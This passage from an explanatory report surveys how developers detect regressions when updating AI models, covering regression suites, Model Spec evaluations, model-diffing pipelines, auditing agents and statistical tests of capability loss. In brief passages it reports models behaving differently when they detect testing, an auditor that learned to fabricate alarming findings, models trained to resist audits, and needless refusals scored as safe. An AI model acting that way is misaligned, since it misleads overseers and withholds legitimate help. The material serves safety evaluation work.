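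The collection shows that ordinary-looking data can have hidden effects, but not how often this happens, because the search kept only datasets that worked. Many of the effects were small, and some did not reappear when Ye and colleagues trained on the same dataset again. Still, 72% of the datasets also had their effect on all five other models they tried, the largest of which was about eight times the size of the original. Only 53% of the datasets that had fooled all the automated judges did so.

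So a developer could ask a frontier model to read the new refusal examples and list possible side effects, then add a test for each. A short list would not justify dropping other tests, because models can miss side effects. For one dataset in five, all three of Ye and colleagues' automated judges failed to identify the behavior even though it was among the eight options they were given.

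## Fixed test suites for behaviors that should stay the same

Nobody can reliably predict which behaviors an update will change, so developers test many of them, including ones that seem unrelated to the edit. Their main tool is a regression suite, a fixed set of tests they run on both the old and the new model.

### Where the tests come from

The spec is the obvious starting point, because tests for every clause leave no rule entirely unchecked. *SpecEval* (2025) does this for the published specs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with 2,360 prompts and 16 models. A grader model judges each response against a statement from the spec.

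Past failures are worth keeping as tests because a retrained model may repeat them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes retesting that model on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) from earlier rounds of testing. Because a model trained on known attacks might learn to recognize only those attacks, half the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker model that had not generated any training data.

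Rules close to the edited one need more tests than distant rules, because they produce the boundary cases.

Tests drawn from ordinary use can catch changes that nobody thought to look for. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent anonymized conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking and had the new model rewrite the last reply. This shows how the new model continues a conversation that its predecessor shaped, but not how a whole conversation with the new model would go. Rare situations also hardly appear in such samples. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 100,000 messages would include about ten.

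For the apology edit, the suite might include these tests:

| Source | Test | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Spec clause | A developer allows only one haiku per reply, and a user asks for three | The model writes one haiku |
| Past failure | A trainee locksmith asks a question that an earlier model wrongly refused | The model answers |
| Nearby rule | A user asks for ways to hurt themselves | The model gives no methods and keeps its empathetic apology |
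| Nearby rule | A user points out an error in a sum | The model admits the error and corrects it |
| Nearby rule | A user wants a letter apologizing to a neighbor | The letter apologizes |
| Ordinary use | A recent conversation ends with a question about a tax form | The answer is correct |

Hard refusals belong in the suite too, but only for the criteria that the edit left alone.

A test can reveal a regression only if the old model passes it, so tests that every recent model passes are still useful. OpenAI retired two sets of tests for prompt injection (instructions hidden in outside text that a model reads) because recent models scored near the maximum on them. Those sets could still detect a serious regression, even though they can no longer measure progress.

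### Running both models on the same tests

Developers freeze the test prompts and need to keep them out of the training data, because a model trained on them may do well on the tests without behaving better elsewhere.

Reusing the old model's published score can be misleading even when the test has kept its name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reported a score of 91.1% for that model on simulated conversations about self-harm. Five months later, the system card for a newer ChatGPT model, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), reported 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 81.6% for GPT-5.3 Instant, which OpenAI had scored again. The newer model therefore scored 8.5 points higher, although a comparison with the originally published score would show a 1-point drop. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and it sometimes updates the models too.

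Each prompt needs several responses from each model because responses to the same prompt vary. If the new model's reply to a message about self-harm is cold 30% of the time, a single sample will miss the problem 70% of the time. The chance that 20 samples all miss it is less than 0.1%.

Running both models on the same prompts also makes losses easier to distinguish from noise. Suppose the old model passes 90 of 100 prompts and the new one passes 82. If they had answered different prompts, the 8-point gap could easily be chance, since its standard error would be about 5 points. With the same prompts, the developer can see which verdicts changed. If eight went from pass to fail and none went the other way, a result this one-sided would occur by chance with probability 2 × 0.5⁸, or about 0.8%. If 16 got worse and 8 got better, the net loss would be the same, but chance would be a much more plausible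 explanation.

Running the old model twice on the same test suite shows how much its results vary by chance. If the old and new models differ by only that much, the difference is weak evidence of a regression.

*Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) automates this kind of comparison for small text classifiers. The tool alters each input in a way that should have a known effect on the answer. Adding extra spaces, for example, should not change it. The tool then compares how often the old and new versions behave as expected, using only inputs that both versions classified correctly before the alteration.

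A pilot study of three updates found 16 regressions in 81 comparisons, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. In one case, retraining raised accuracy at judging how two sentences relate from 46.5% to 72.6%. But among the 7,513 items that both versions got right, the share of answers that stayed correct when extra spaces were added fell from 69.1% to 44.7%.

These classifiers are much simpler than chat models, but the method applies to both. For example, a message about self-harm should get an equally warm reply if the user types it in lowercase with spelling mistakes. Developers still need the ordinary comparison, because the matched items leave out every question that only the new version gets wrong.

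### OpenAI's Model Spec Evals

Guo and Wolfe's suite, which OpenAI released in March 2026, has 596 prompts for 225 focus areas, each an important clause of the Model Spec. Models such as GPT-5 helped write the prompts and rubrics, and at least one researcher reviewed every prompt.

The published results for OpenAI's *Model Spec Evals* used 20 responses per prompt and five grades per response, or 59,600 grades for each model, according to the code's instructions. Grading is expensive because the grader receives the whole Spec every time. In an example run with one response and one grade per prompt, the grader processed about 129 times as much text as the model being tested.

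Guo and Wolfe report these compliance rates:

| Model | Compliance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Guo and Wolfe note that some of the apparent improvement comes from changes to the Spec since OpenAI trained the older models. The latest Thinking model scores two points below GPT-5 Thinking, a net loss of about 12 prompts. But GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader, and it may have given higher scores to responses like its own. A developer could check this by regrading both models' responses with a different model.

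#### What fewer than three prompts per area can reveal

The suite averages 2.6 prompts per area, which is enough to detect when a model stops following a clause altogether. But the developer has to check each area separately, because a complete failure in one typical area lowers the overall score by only 0.4 points.

Partial failures are much easier to miss. If a model breaks a rule in 10% of the situations where the rule applies, three randomly chosen prompts will all miss the problem 73% of the time (0.9³). Sampling 20 responses to each prompt measures behavior on those three prompts more precisely but doesn't test any new situations. The developer would need 29 different prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

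Guo and Wolfe describe the suite as a low-resolution view and use other evaluations for detail. The suite tests only text, not images or tasks in which the model acts as an agent, and its prompts are everyday requests rather than attempts to trick the model. A model could pass every prompt and still drop its empathetic apology late in a long, difficult conversation.

#### After the October 2026 rewrite

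Guo and Wolfe planned to update the suite along with the Spec, but OpenAI does not appear to have released a newer version by early December 2026. One of the suite's five sections covers style, and many of its tests are out of date because most style rules have been removed.

The suite also lacks tests written for the new rules. The Spec now has a section on using context such as past chats and memories. Mowshowitz quotes another new rule, that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation. Testing that rule properly requires agent tasks.

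OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" its new rulebook (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), so low scores on an updated test suite would not necessarily be regressions.

### The ChatGPT update of October 3, 2025

OpenAI has published unusually detailed results for an update to ChatGPT's default model that changed how it responds to people in distress. Alongside the update, OpenAI edited the Model Spec to make some existing goals more explicit, such as respecting users' real-world relationships and avoiding affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be related to mental distress. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal responses, rating the model's replies and giving other advice.

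OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new model with the version from August 15. The safety scores are the percentage of responses that the grader did not mark as disallowed:

| Test | August 15 | October 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new test) | 27.3 | 92.6 |
| Emotional reliance (new test) | 50.7 | 97.6 |
| Self-harm: intent | 87.4 | 93.3 |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5 | 89.0 |
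| Sexual: exploitative | 78.5 | 91.0 |
| Illicit: nonviolent | 72.0 | 80.0 |
| Hate: threatening | 78.0 | 79.1 |
| Extremism | 93.3 | 92.5 |
| Factual questions: correct answers | 46 | 44 |
| Factual questions: hallucination rate (lower is better) | 49 | 52 |

Scores also rose in the five remaining categories of disallowed content and on all four jailbreak tests. Extremism was the only safety category in the addendum's main table where the score fell. OpenAI doesn't give the size of that test set, but if it had 120 prompts, the drop would amount to one changed verdict. Factual accuracy also fell by two points, which might be noise.

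#### Why the targeted gains look so large

OpenAI built these tests around conversations its existing models handled badly and says the error rates do not represent average use. Choosing tests this way exaggerates the difference between an old model and a new one.

If the old model fails on 50 of 1,000 conversations and the new model fails on a different 50, both are 95% reliable. But on a test made only from the old model's 50 failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one scores 100%, because the test leaves out every conversation the new model fails on. In practice, the old model would pass some of the test conversations on a second try, but the test would still favor the new model.

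The same selection makes losses hard to detect. The August model passed only 27.3% of the mental health tests, so most of them couldn't show a good response getting worse. If the developer tested the apology edit only on self-harm conversations that the old model handled coldly, the results couldn't show whether the edit had made warm replies cold. The developer would also need conversations that the old model handled well.

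#### Comparison with production and clinicians

OpenAI also estimated the change in real conversations and had clinicians compare the new model with GPT-4o. For each measure, this table gives the percentage fall in undesired responses:

| Area | Offline tests, against August GPT-5 | Production estimate, against August GPT-5 | Clinicians, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 90% | 65% | 39% |
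| Emotional reliance | 95% | 80% | 42% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 61% | 65% | 52% |

The offline figures are relative changes in failure rates. On mental health, for example, failures fell from 72.7% to 7.4% of responses, a 90% reduction. The self-harm figure comes from a separate set of more than 1,000 conversations, on which compliance rose from 77% to 91%.

In the two areas with new tests, the offline reduction is larger than the one in production, as expected from the selection effect. The production estimates also have problems, because OpenAI first has to find the relevant conversations. If one message in 10,000 is relevant and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the others, it produces about 100 false alarms for each real case. For self-harm, the estimate also includes the effect of additional safeguards OpenAI rolled out at the same time.

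The clinicians' numbers are lower still, but are measured against a different baseline. If their 39% and the production estimate of 65% applied to the same conversations, the August model would have failed about 1.7 times as often as GPT-4o (0.61 / 0.35). That may be true, or the clinicians may have had harder conversations or stricter standards. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison by clinicians of the August and October models, which would have helped settle this.

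#### Behaviors missing from the published results

The addendum has no results for coding, mathematics, instruction following, writing style or warmth. It also has no test of needless refusals. Because a refusal counts as a safe response, a model that refused everything would score 100% in every safety category. The broad rise in safety scores could therefore mean that the October model handles these requests better or just that it is more cautious.

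Suppose a novelist asks for a monologue by a character who thinks passing planes are stealing his thoughts. A model trained to recognize delusions might respond with breathing exercises and a crisis line. That response would pass the published safety tests. OpenAI may have tested for such mistakes privately, and the GPT-6 Astra card reports on needless refusals alongside safety.

### Regressions in 2026 system cards

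Some later system cards report clear losses between versions. GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March 2026, was meant to have fewer unnecessary caveats and dead ends than its predecessor, so the update was partly a change in manner, like the apology edit. OpenAI found that the model's score fell from 92.6% to 86.6% on disallowed sexual content and from 92.3% to 89.5% on self-harm, but rose from 83.2% to 92.1% on nonviolent illicit behavior. OpenAI doesn't say whether the change in manner caused any of these shifts.

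In the same card, the overall score on the consensus criteria of the medical benchmark HealthBench fell by only 0.5 points, to 95.3%. But the score for knowing when to ask for more context before referring a possible emergency fell by 10.1 points, while the model got better at expressing uncertainty when certainty was impossible.

For its August 2026 release, OpenAI ran several versions of ChatGPT's model on the same tests. These are the percentages of safe responses in three areas:

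| Version | Gore | Sexual content | Simulated self-harm conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 81.2 | 88.8 | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 60.4 | 83.6 | 83.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 79.7 | 98.9 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 82.7 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 76.5 | 91.4 | 90.1 |

OpenAI had already identified gore and sexual content as exceptions when it compared GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant, and both scores recovered with the May update. GPT-5.6 Sol then did worse than the June update in all three areas, and OpenAI treats these differences as real regressions. In the self-harm conversations, the share of unsafe replies rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol is still better than the original GPT-5.5 Instant in all three areas. Developers need to compare a new model with its immediate predecessor to see what users are about to lose, but a fixed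 older baseline also helps, because small losses can add up without any single update looking bad.

OpenAI did not see more undesirable replies about self-harm when it tried GPT-5.6 Sol with real users, and is investigating why this result differs from the offline test. The offline test uses adversarial simulated users and long conversations, so it may exaggerate a problem that seldom occurs in practice. But OpenAI doesn't report how many relevant conversations the online trial included, so it's unclear how large an increase the trial could have detected.

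A low score can also come from a faulty test. OpenAI traced one of GPT-5.5's low scores to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, but its policies permit such translations. Other drops are too small to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.6% on extremism, compared with 94.3% for the June update, a difference that OpenAI does not consider statistically significant. All six extremism scores in that card are consistent with a set of 53 prompts. If the set is that size, the 3.7-point drop comes from two prompts.

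## Open-ended comparison of the old and new models

A fixed suite can reveal a change only if someone thought to test for it. After the apology edit, a developer will probably check replies about self-harm, because the link is easy to guess. Few would think to check whether the new model answers bereaved people with a list of symptoms.

In an open-ended comparison, the developer gives the old and new models the same prompts and searches their responses for systematic differences, without having to guess in advance what those differences are. A language model can do the searching, but if asked for differences it will usually report some, even between two batches of responses from the same model. So the developer also has to test whether the reported differences are real.

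### Proposing and testing differences

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, describe a pipeline that does both:

1. An algorithm sorts the prompts into contexts, which are groups of prompts with similar meanings.
2. Both models respond to every prompt under the same settings. Some prompts in each context are for proposing differences, and the rest are held out for testing them.
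3. For each context, GPT-5 reads about 20 responses from each model and describes how they differ in at most 100 words.
4. A cheaper model receives the description and one held-out response, without being told which model wrote it. It rates from 0 to 100 how well the response fits the description of the old model. It does this for 80 to 400 responses per description.
5. A statistical test keeps the descriptions that helped the cheaper model tell the two models apart.
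6. GPT-5 summarizes the surviving descriptions as a list of themes.

Pope and colleagues measure how well a description separates the models by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random response from the old model gets a higher rating than a random response from the new one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose 10% of the old model's replies are curt and 30% of the new model's are. A rater that recognized curtness perfectly and used no other clue would reach an AUC of 0.60.

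Testing many descriptions produces false alarms. If the two models behaved identically and each of 135 descriptions had a 5% chance of passing by luck, about seven would pass. Pope and colleagues therefore control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among those accepted. They rank the descriptions by p-value (the probability of a separation at least this strong if the description were useless), starting with the smallest. Then they find the last description in the ranking whose p-value is no higher than

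(rank / number of descriptions) × 0.05

and accept it along with everything ranked above it. With 135 descriptions, the threshold is 0.00037 for the top one and 0.015 for the 41st. If 41 descriptions pass, no more than about two of them should be false on average.

### Recovering planted personas

Pope and colleagues checked that the pipeline finds real differences by planting some. They compared Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the same model instructed to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a Buddhist, a narcissist or someone who wants to be popular. They used 36 personas and 36 contexts, one about each persona. To look for each planted persona, they used the 35 contexts that weren't about it.

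The pipeline ran four times for each persona, and every run produced at least one description that matched the persona. On average, 65% of the off-target contexts produced at least one matching description. Another model labeled which descriptions matched, and its labels agreed with those of two human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other. The mean AUC was 0.94 on held-out responses from the same context and 0.88 on responses from other contexts.

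This test is much weaker evidence about subtle changes. The prompts gave the model a whole character to play, and Pope and colleagues had picked personas that show up clearly in open-ended text. Counting a run as successful if one context in 35 reveals the persona is also lenient. Even in this test, weakly expressed personas were hard to find. Gemini seldom voiced opposition to LGBTQ rights even when instructed to, and only 10% of contexts revealed that persona, compared with 88% for a desire to influence the world. A side effect of the apology edit could easily be subtler than either persona.

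### Three changes to real models

Pope and colleagues then applied the pipeline to three models that other methods had changed. One was a Llama model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. In another, they had edited ten facts. The third was a version of Llama 2 trained to forget Harry Potter. The prompts came from three collections: statements that the model could agree or disagree with, openings of Wikipedia sentences to complete, and questions that invite common misconceptions. This table gives the average number of descriptions that passed:

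| Change | Statements (of 135) | Sentence openings (of 50) | Questions (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten edited facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The factual edits are the most relevant to a rule edit because they were meant to change very little. Pope and colleagues wrote new answers directly into the model's weights, for example that a man named Abel Seyler was living in Tirana when he died. On a standard persona test, which measures how likely the model is to answer "yes" or "no" to each statement, the probabilities moved by only about 1.5 percentage points on average.

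The free text had changed much more. When completing sentences about entertainers, the edited model often turned them into political exiles or prisoners with ties to Albania or the Soviet Union. On statements about neuroticism, the original model told empathetic stories about distress, while the edited one cited diagnoses and psychological scales. That description had an AUC of 0.73, although the yes-or-no score had moved by only half a percentage point. The edited model also seemed more willing to justify deception, but the evidence is weaker, with an AUC of 0.58 in the example Pope and colleagues give.

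The models were small, and editing weights directly differs from post-training, so the results don't predict how far the effects of a rule edit would spread. They do show that a developer shouldn't test warmth by asking the model whether it would comfort someone, because it could still answer "yes" after its actual replies had turned clinical.

In the Harry Potter results, no descriptions passed on the 135 groups of statements. This helps with the question of false alarms, because it shows that the pipeline does not always report differences between two models. But on sentence openings, the changed model more often left blanks or gave vague and incorrect answers. Anyone who used only the statements would have seen no effect. The prompts for an open-ended comparison should therefore be at least as varied as those in the regression suite.

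### Cost and missed changes

Proposing and testing a description cost about 9 cents on average, so the 200 descriptions for each changed model cost about $18. This doesn't include the cost of generating the 16,000 to 82,000 responses for each change and prompt collection.

The number of findings depends on which model rates the responses. When Pope and colleagues replaced their rater with either of two alternatives, only about half as many descriptions of the factual edits passed. A short list of differences may therefore mean the rater was weak.

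The pipeline is likely to miss rare changes. If a new kind of reply appears in 2% of responses, there is about a two-in-three chance that it will be missing from the 20 examples given to GPT-5. Pope and colleagues also cut responses off at 112 tokens (roughly 80 words) and tested only single replies, so they could not have found a change that appears late in a conversation.

The intended change can also obscure other differences. After the apology edit, the most obvious difference between hard refusals is the missing apology, and GPT-5 might describe it repeatedly. Pope and colleagues reduce such repetition by periodically summarizing the differences already found and telling GPT-5 to look for others. A developer could include the missing apology in that summary from the start.

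### Comparing ordinary conversations

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. A language model listed the differences between the two models' responses to each prompt, and the researchers grouped similar differences under a single description. On 500 new prompts, they then measured how often each described difference appeared and, when it did, how often it pointed to the right model.

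Keeping these measures separate makes it easier to notice rare but serious changes. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the description "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" applied to only 3.4% of the pairs, but it identified the right model in all of them. A single combined score could have ranked this change below a trivial difference in formatting.

Kempf and colleagues also compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and found changes that Google had not documented. They confirmed by counting that the share of responses with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%.

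The method failed on a model trained to assume that its user is a woman. It detected real side effects of the training, which were shorter and less detailed answers, but not the assumption itself. Few of the prompts could have revealed the assumption, and the model rarely showed it even on those. A second method, which looked for differences in how a third model internally represented the responses, also missed the assumption.

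### Auditing agents

An auditing agent is a language model that holds whole conversations with the model under test, so it can find behavior that single prompts miss. Anthropic released an open-source version called Petri in October 2025. Its auditor plays the user and simulates any tools, and a judge model scores the transcripts for behaviors such as deception and sycophancy. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

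Models can often detect that they are being tested, and may then behave differently. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make test conversations more realistic, and 70 new scenarios. Petri 3.0, released in May 2026, introduced an add-on called Dish, which can run tests with the system prompt and surrounding software the model would have in real use. Anthropic also handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that no AI company would control the tool.

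Petri searches broadly, while its companion tool, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), measures how common a known behavior is. From a written description of the behavior, Bloom generates scenarios that might bring it out, runs the conversations and scores each from 1 to 10. In a test with ten quirks planted through system prompts, Bloom separated the altered model from the original on nine. The exception was self-promotion, which the original model already did just as much. As in the persona test, the quirks came from instructions, so the test doesn't show how well Bloom detects small effects of training.

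Auditing agents make exact comparison harder because they adapt to each reply. The old and new models may end up in different conversations, and the auditor's choices could explain part of any difference in their scores. Results also vary by auditor. A model with one planted quirk, growing steadily more peppy, scored about 6 points higher than the original with most auditors, but only 1 point higher with GPT-5. A developer should use the same auditor for both models and repeat the runs. Bloom can also send both models identical single prompts, but this leaves out the longer conversations. Meridian Labs tells users of *Petri Bloom*, a newer version built on Petri, to report the full configuration with their results.

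An auditor can also raise false alarms. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an auditor for finding concerning behavior, and it learned to manufacture alarming results. They got better results when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and half of the training used models with nothing planted in them. The trained auditor, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, then scored 99.6 out of 100 for avoiding false positives and slightly outperformed Claude Opus 4.6 on audit quality. But Rosu and Wang cite a 2026 benchmark, AuditBench, on which auditing systems in current use largely failed against models trained to resist them, so an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model's behavior is unchanged.

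### Comparing the models' internals

Reviewers who only read responses cannot detect a change that never appears in them. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's internals might have exposed the hidden assumption about the user's gender. Researchers call comparing the internals of two models "model diffing", though some, including Kempf and colleagues, also use the term for comparing responses.

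One way to compare the old and new models is to look at the probabilities they assign to every possible next word as they write. Suppose the probability of "sorry" at some point in a reply falls from 5% to 0.5%. A few sampled replies would probably look the same, since even the old model would usually have written something else, but the probabilities show a tenfold drop. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses such shifts to find what fine-tuning changed, and can detect them even on text unrelated to the changed behavior. Kempf and colleagues tried a similar idea, but the differences they found were mostly in formatting.

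Other methods compare activations, the numbers a model computes internally. A crosscoder is a small network that learns a shared dictionary of patterns in both models' activations, so researchers can look for patterns that changed. Earlier crosscoders had trouble with narrow fine-tuning, such as a patch run on one rule. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by prioritizing patterns that differ between the models. It reliably found the patterns that caused the new behavior in ten deliberately altered models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. However, it did no better than the best methods that don't learn a dictionary, and the models were far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots.

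Even a clear internal difference needs interpretation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that it is hard to tell whether fine-tuning produced a given feature in the fine-tuned model. A pattern that responds to apologies might have weakened because the model apologizes less in hard refusals, as intended, or because it has become colder in general. The developer has to check the model's replies to find out which. Companies that reach a model only through an API can't use activations.

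### Turning a difference into a fixed test

A person has to decide whether a difference is a regression under the current rules, because none of these methods can determine that. More tables in Gemini's answers, for example, might help one user and annoy another.

Suppose a comparison after the apology edit produces this description: "Replies to bereaved users are shorter, express less sympathy and more often list symptoms of depression." The description could pass the blinded test because of the difference in length alone. Pope and colleagues warn that accepted descriptions often combine several differences and that some parts may be inaccurate. The developer should therefore test each part separately and read some of the replies.

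If the loss of sympathy is real, people who know the spec decide whether it breaks a rule. If it does, the developer writes new prompts about bereavement, because the problem may look worse than it is on the prompts that revealed it. Bloom could help generate the new prompts. The developer then writes a grading criterion, checks that the grader applies it correctly and adds the test to the regression suite.

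If the shorter replies are acceptable, the developer can record that decision so that reviewers don't investigate the same difference after the next update.

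## Capability checks and the size of loss they can rule out

Retraining a model to follow a new rule about apologies can also make it worse at arithmetic. Developers therefore run benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, on both the old and the new model. The scores often differ by a point or two, and the developer has to work out whether the new model has lost any ability.

### Which abilities to recheck

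The edit could plausibly harm any of these five abilities:

| Ability | Typical test | How the apology edit might harm it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Hard science questions (GPQA) | Curter replies contain less working |
| Coding | Short programs that the tester runs (HumanEval) | Shorter programs skip unusual inputs |
| Factual accuracy | Short questions with one right answer (SimpleQA) | The model guesses where it used to say "I'm sorry, I don't know" |
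| Instruction following | Requests with conditions that a program can check (IFEval) | The model leaves out a polite phrase that the user asked for |
| Tool use | Tasks that need searches or running code | The model stops admitting that a step failed |

Published checks often cover only some capabilities. Mu and colleagues used GPQA, MMLU (exam questions on many subjects), and two tests of completing ordinary text, HellaSwag and Lambada. They didn't report results for coding, instruction following or tool use.

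A score can also change because of how the test extracts the answers. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed the rule for extracting the final answer from one model's replies to math problems, and the score on the same replies rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. After the apology edit, the model's replies might become shorter and leave out the line "The answer is 412" that the scoring program needs. If the prompt asked for that line, the model has become worse at following instructions, but its arithmetic may be fine.

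### Finding no difference and ruling one out

A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large. A small test can miss even a large loss, so a nonsignificant difference does not prove that nothing changed.

A confidence interval shows how large a loss the test could have missed. It is a range calculated so that, if someone repeated the test many times, 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. The usual formula is

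difference ± 1.96 × standard error

where the standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance.

The developer also needs a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they are willing to accept. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives a short recipe: set the margin before running the test, calculate the 95% interval, and claim non-inferiority only if the whole interval is on the acceptable side of the margin. With a margin of 2 points, four results are possible (a negative loss is a gain):

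| 95% interval for the loss | Significant loss? | Loss of 2 points ruled out? |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 to 1.4 | no | yes |
| −0.9 to 3.9 | no | no |
| 0.4 to 1.6 | yes | yes |
| 2.3 to 4.1 | yes | no |

The third row is possible because a large test can detect a loss too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of English and Korean puzzles, found statistically significant differences between the languages for four models. The largest was 4.8 points, well inside its margin of 10.

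*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a 2-point margin for accuracy, the smallest difference its comparisons could detect, and recommends a smaller margin where mistakes have serious consequences. A margin based on how much loss users can tolerate is easier to defend than one based on the size of the test.

Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model (one stored with less precise numbers so that it costs less to run) was equivalent to the original. None of the claims had a numerical margin set in advance.

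### The rule-based rewards results

Mu and colleagues conclude that rule-based rewards do not affect performance on common benchmarks. These are their scores for the helpful-only model and the model trained with the rules, with standard errors in parentheses. The last two columns are calculated from them:

| Benchmark | Without the rules | With the rules | Loss | 95% interval for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
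| MMLU | 75.9 (0.8) | 74.4 (0.9) | 1.5 | −0.9 to 3.9 |
| Lambada | 90.9 (1.3) | 90.0 (1.3) | 0.9 | −2.7 to 4.5 |
| HellaSwag | 94.0 (1.1) | 94.1 (1.1) | −0.1 | −3.1 to 2.9 |
| GPQA | 38.5 (2.0) | 38.8 (2.0) | −0.3 | −5.8 to 5.2 |

For MMLU, the standard error of the difference is √(0.8² + 0.9²) = 1.2, so the interval is 1.5 ± 2.4.

None of the losses is statistically significant, but every interval includes a loss of 2 points. The model could have lost nearly 4 points on MMLU and 5 on GPQA, even though it scored slightly higher on GPQA with the rules.

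*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the tightest margin its data support instead of a pass or fail. The intervals in the table would have let Mu and colleagues rule out losses above 3.9, 4.5, 2.9 and 5.2 points. That is much weaker than a claim of no effect, though the results don't show that the rules did any harm.

These intervals are calculated as if the models had answered different questions, so a question-by-question comparison would probably give narrower ones. But the intervals also leave out how much the scores would change if Mu and colleagues trained the model again. They averaged five checkpoints from near the end of a training run because results after reinforcement learning vary a lot, but the errors they report are still about what the choice of questions alone would produce. On one set of 198 prompts, for example, a score of 95.5% has a sampling error of √(0.955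 × 0.045 / 198) = 1.5%, which is the error they give.

### OpenAI's factual accuracy results

The factual test in OpenAI's results for the October 2025 update to ChatGPT was SimpleQA, which has about 4,000 questions. Accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.44, and the hallucination rate rose from 0.49 to 0.52. OpenAI didn't publish error bars, but a reader can estimate them by treating the two models' results as independent samples:

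| Measure | Change for the worse | Standard error | Change / error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2 points | 1.1 | 1.8 | −0.2 to 4.2 |
| Hallucination rate | 3 points | 1.1 | 2.7 | 0.8 to 5.2 |

The fall in accuracy is just short of the 1.96 standard errors required for significance, while the rise in hallucinations is significant. The two changes aren't independent evidence, because a correct answer that becomes a false one counts in both. Because the figures are rounded to two digits, the unrounded drop in accuracy could be anywhere from 1 to 3 points.

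Paired data, which show how both models did on each question, could show whether the drop was due to chance. If the verdict changed on 10% of the questions, the standard error would fall to √(0.10 / 4,000), or 0.5 points. A 2-point drop would then be 4 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. If 30% of the verdicts changed, the same drop would be 2.3 standard errors. OpenAI has these data, but the addendum does not include them.

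### Counting fixed and broken answers

Suppose the models from before and after the apology edit answer the same 2,000 questions. The new model corrects 100 of the old model's wrong answers but misses 80 questions that the old model got right, so the overall score rises by 1 percentage point.

McNemar's test, from 1947, ignores the questions on which both models were right or both were wrong. If the models are equally good, fixed and broken answers should be about equally common. The test statistic is

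(broken − fixed)² / (broken + fixed)

which here is 20² / 180 = 2.2. A significant result requires at least 3.84, so the gain could easily be chance.

The 95% interval for the change in score runs from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 2.3. The new model therefore passes a check that allows a loss of up to 1 point, even though it gets 80 questions wrong that the old model got right. Most of those 80 could be in a single subject, such as tax law.

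*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-sided version of the test, which tests only for losses. On about 20,000 questions, it detected a drop of only 0.3 points in a 70-billion-parameter model run with less precise numbers.

They also show that changed answers alone don't prove a loss. When they ran the same model twice with randomness turned off, 1.3% of the verdicts changed because of rounding errors in the hardware. They also tested two compressed versions of a smaller model. One changed 8.7% of the verdicts and was as accurate as the original, and the other changed 9.0% and was 0.8 points less accurate.

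### Research on broken answers

This line of work began with image classifiers. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls an item a "negative flip" if the old model got it right and the new one gets it wrong, and defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test items that flip this way. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide instead by the number of items the old model got right. If the old model answered 1,400 of the 2,000 questions correctly, the 80 broken answers are 4.0% by the first definition and 5.7% by the second.

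Sheng and Lu credit Xie and colleagues with bringing the idea to language processing in 2021. *MUSCLE* (2024) measured negative flips in updates such as Llama 1 to Llama 2. The rate exceeded 60% in some cases and tended to be higher when the overall gain from the update was smaller. The highest rates may partly reflect tasks such as summarization, where even a slightly lower score can count as a flip.

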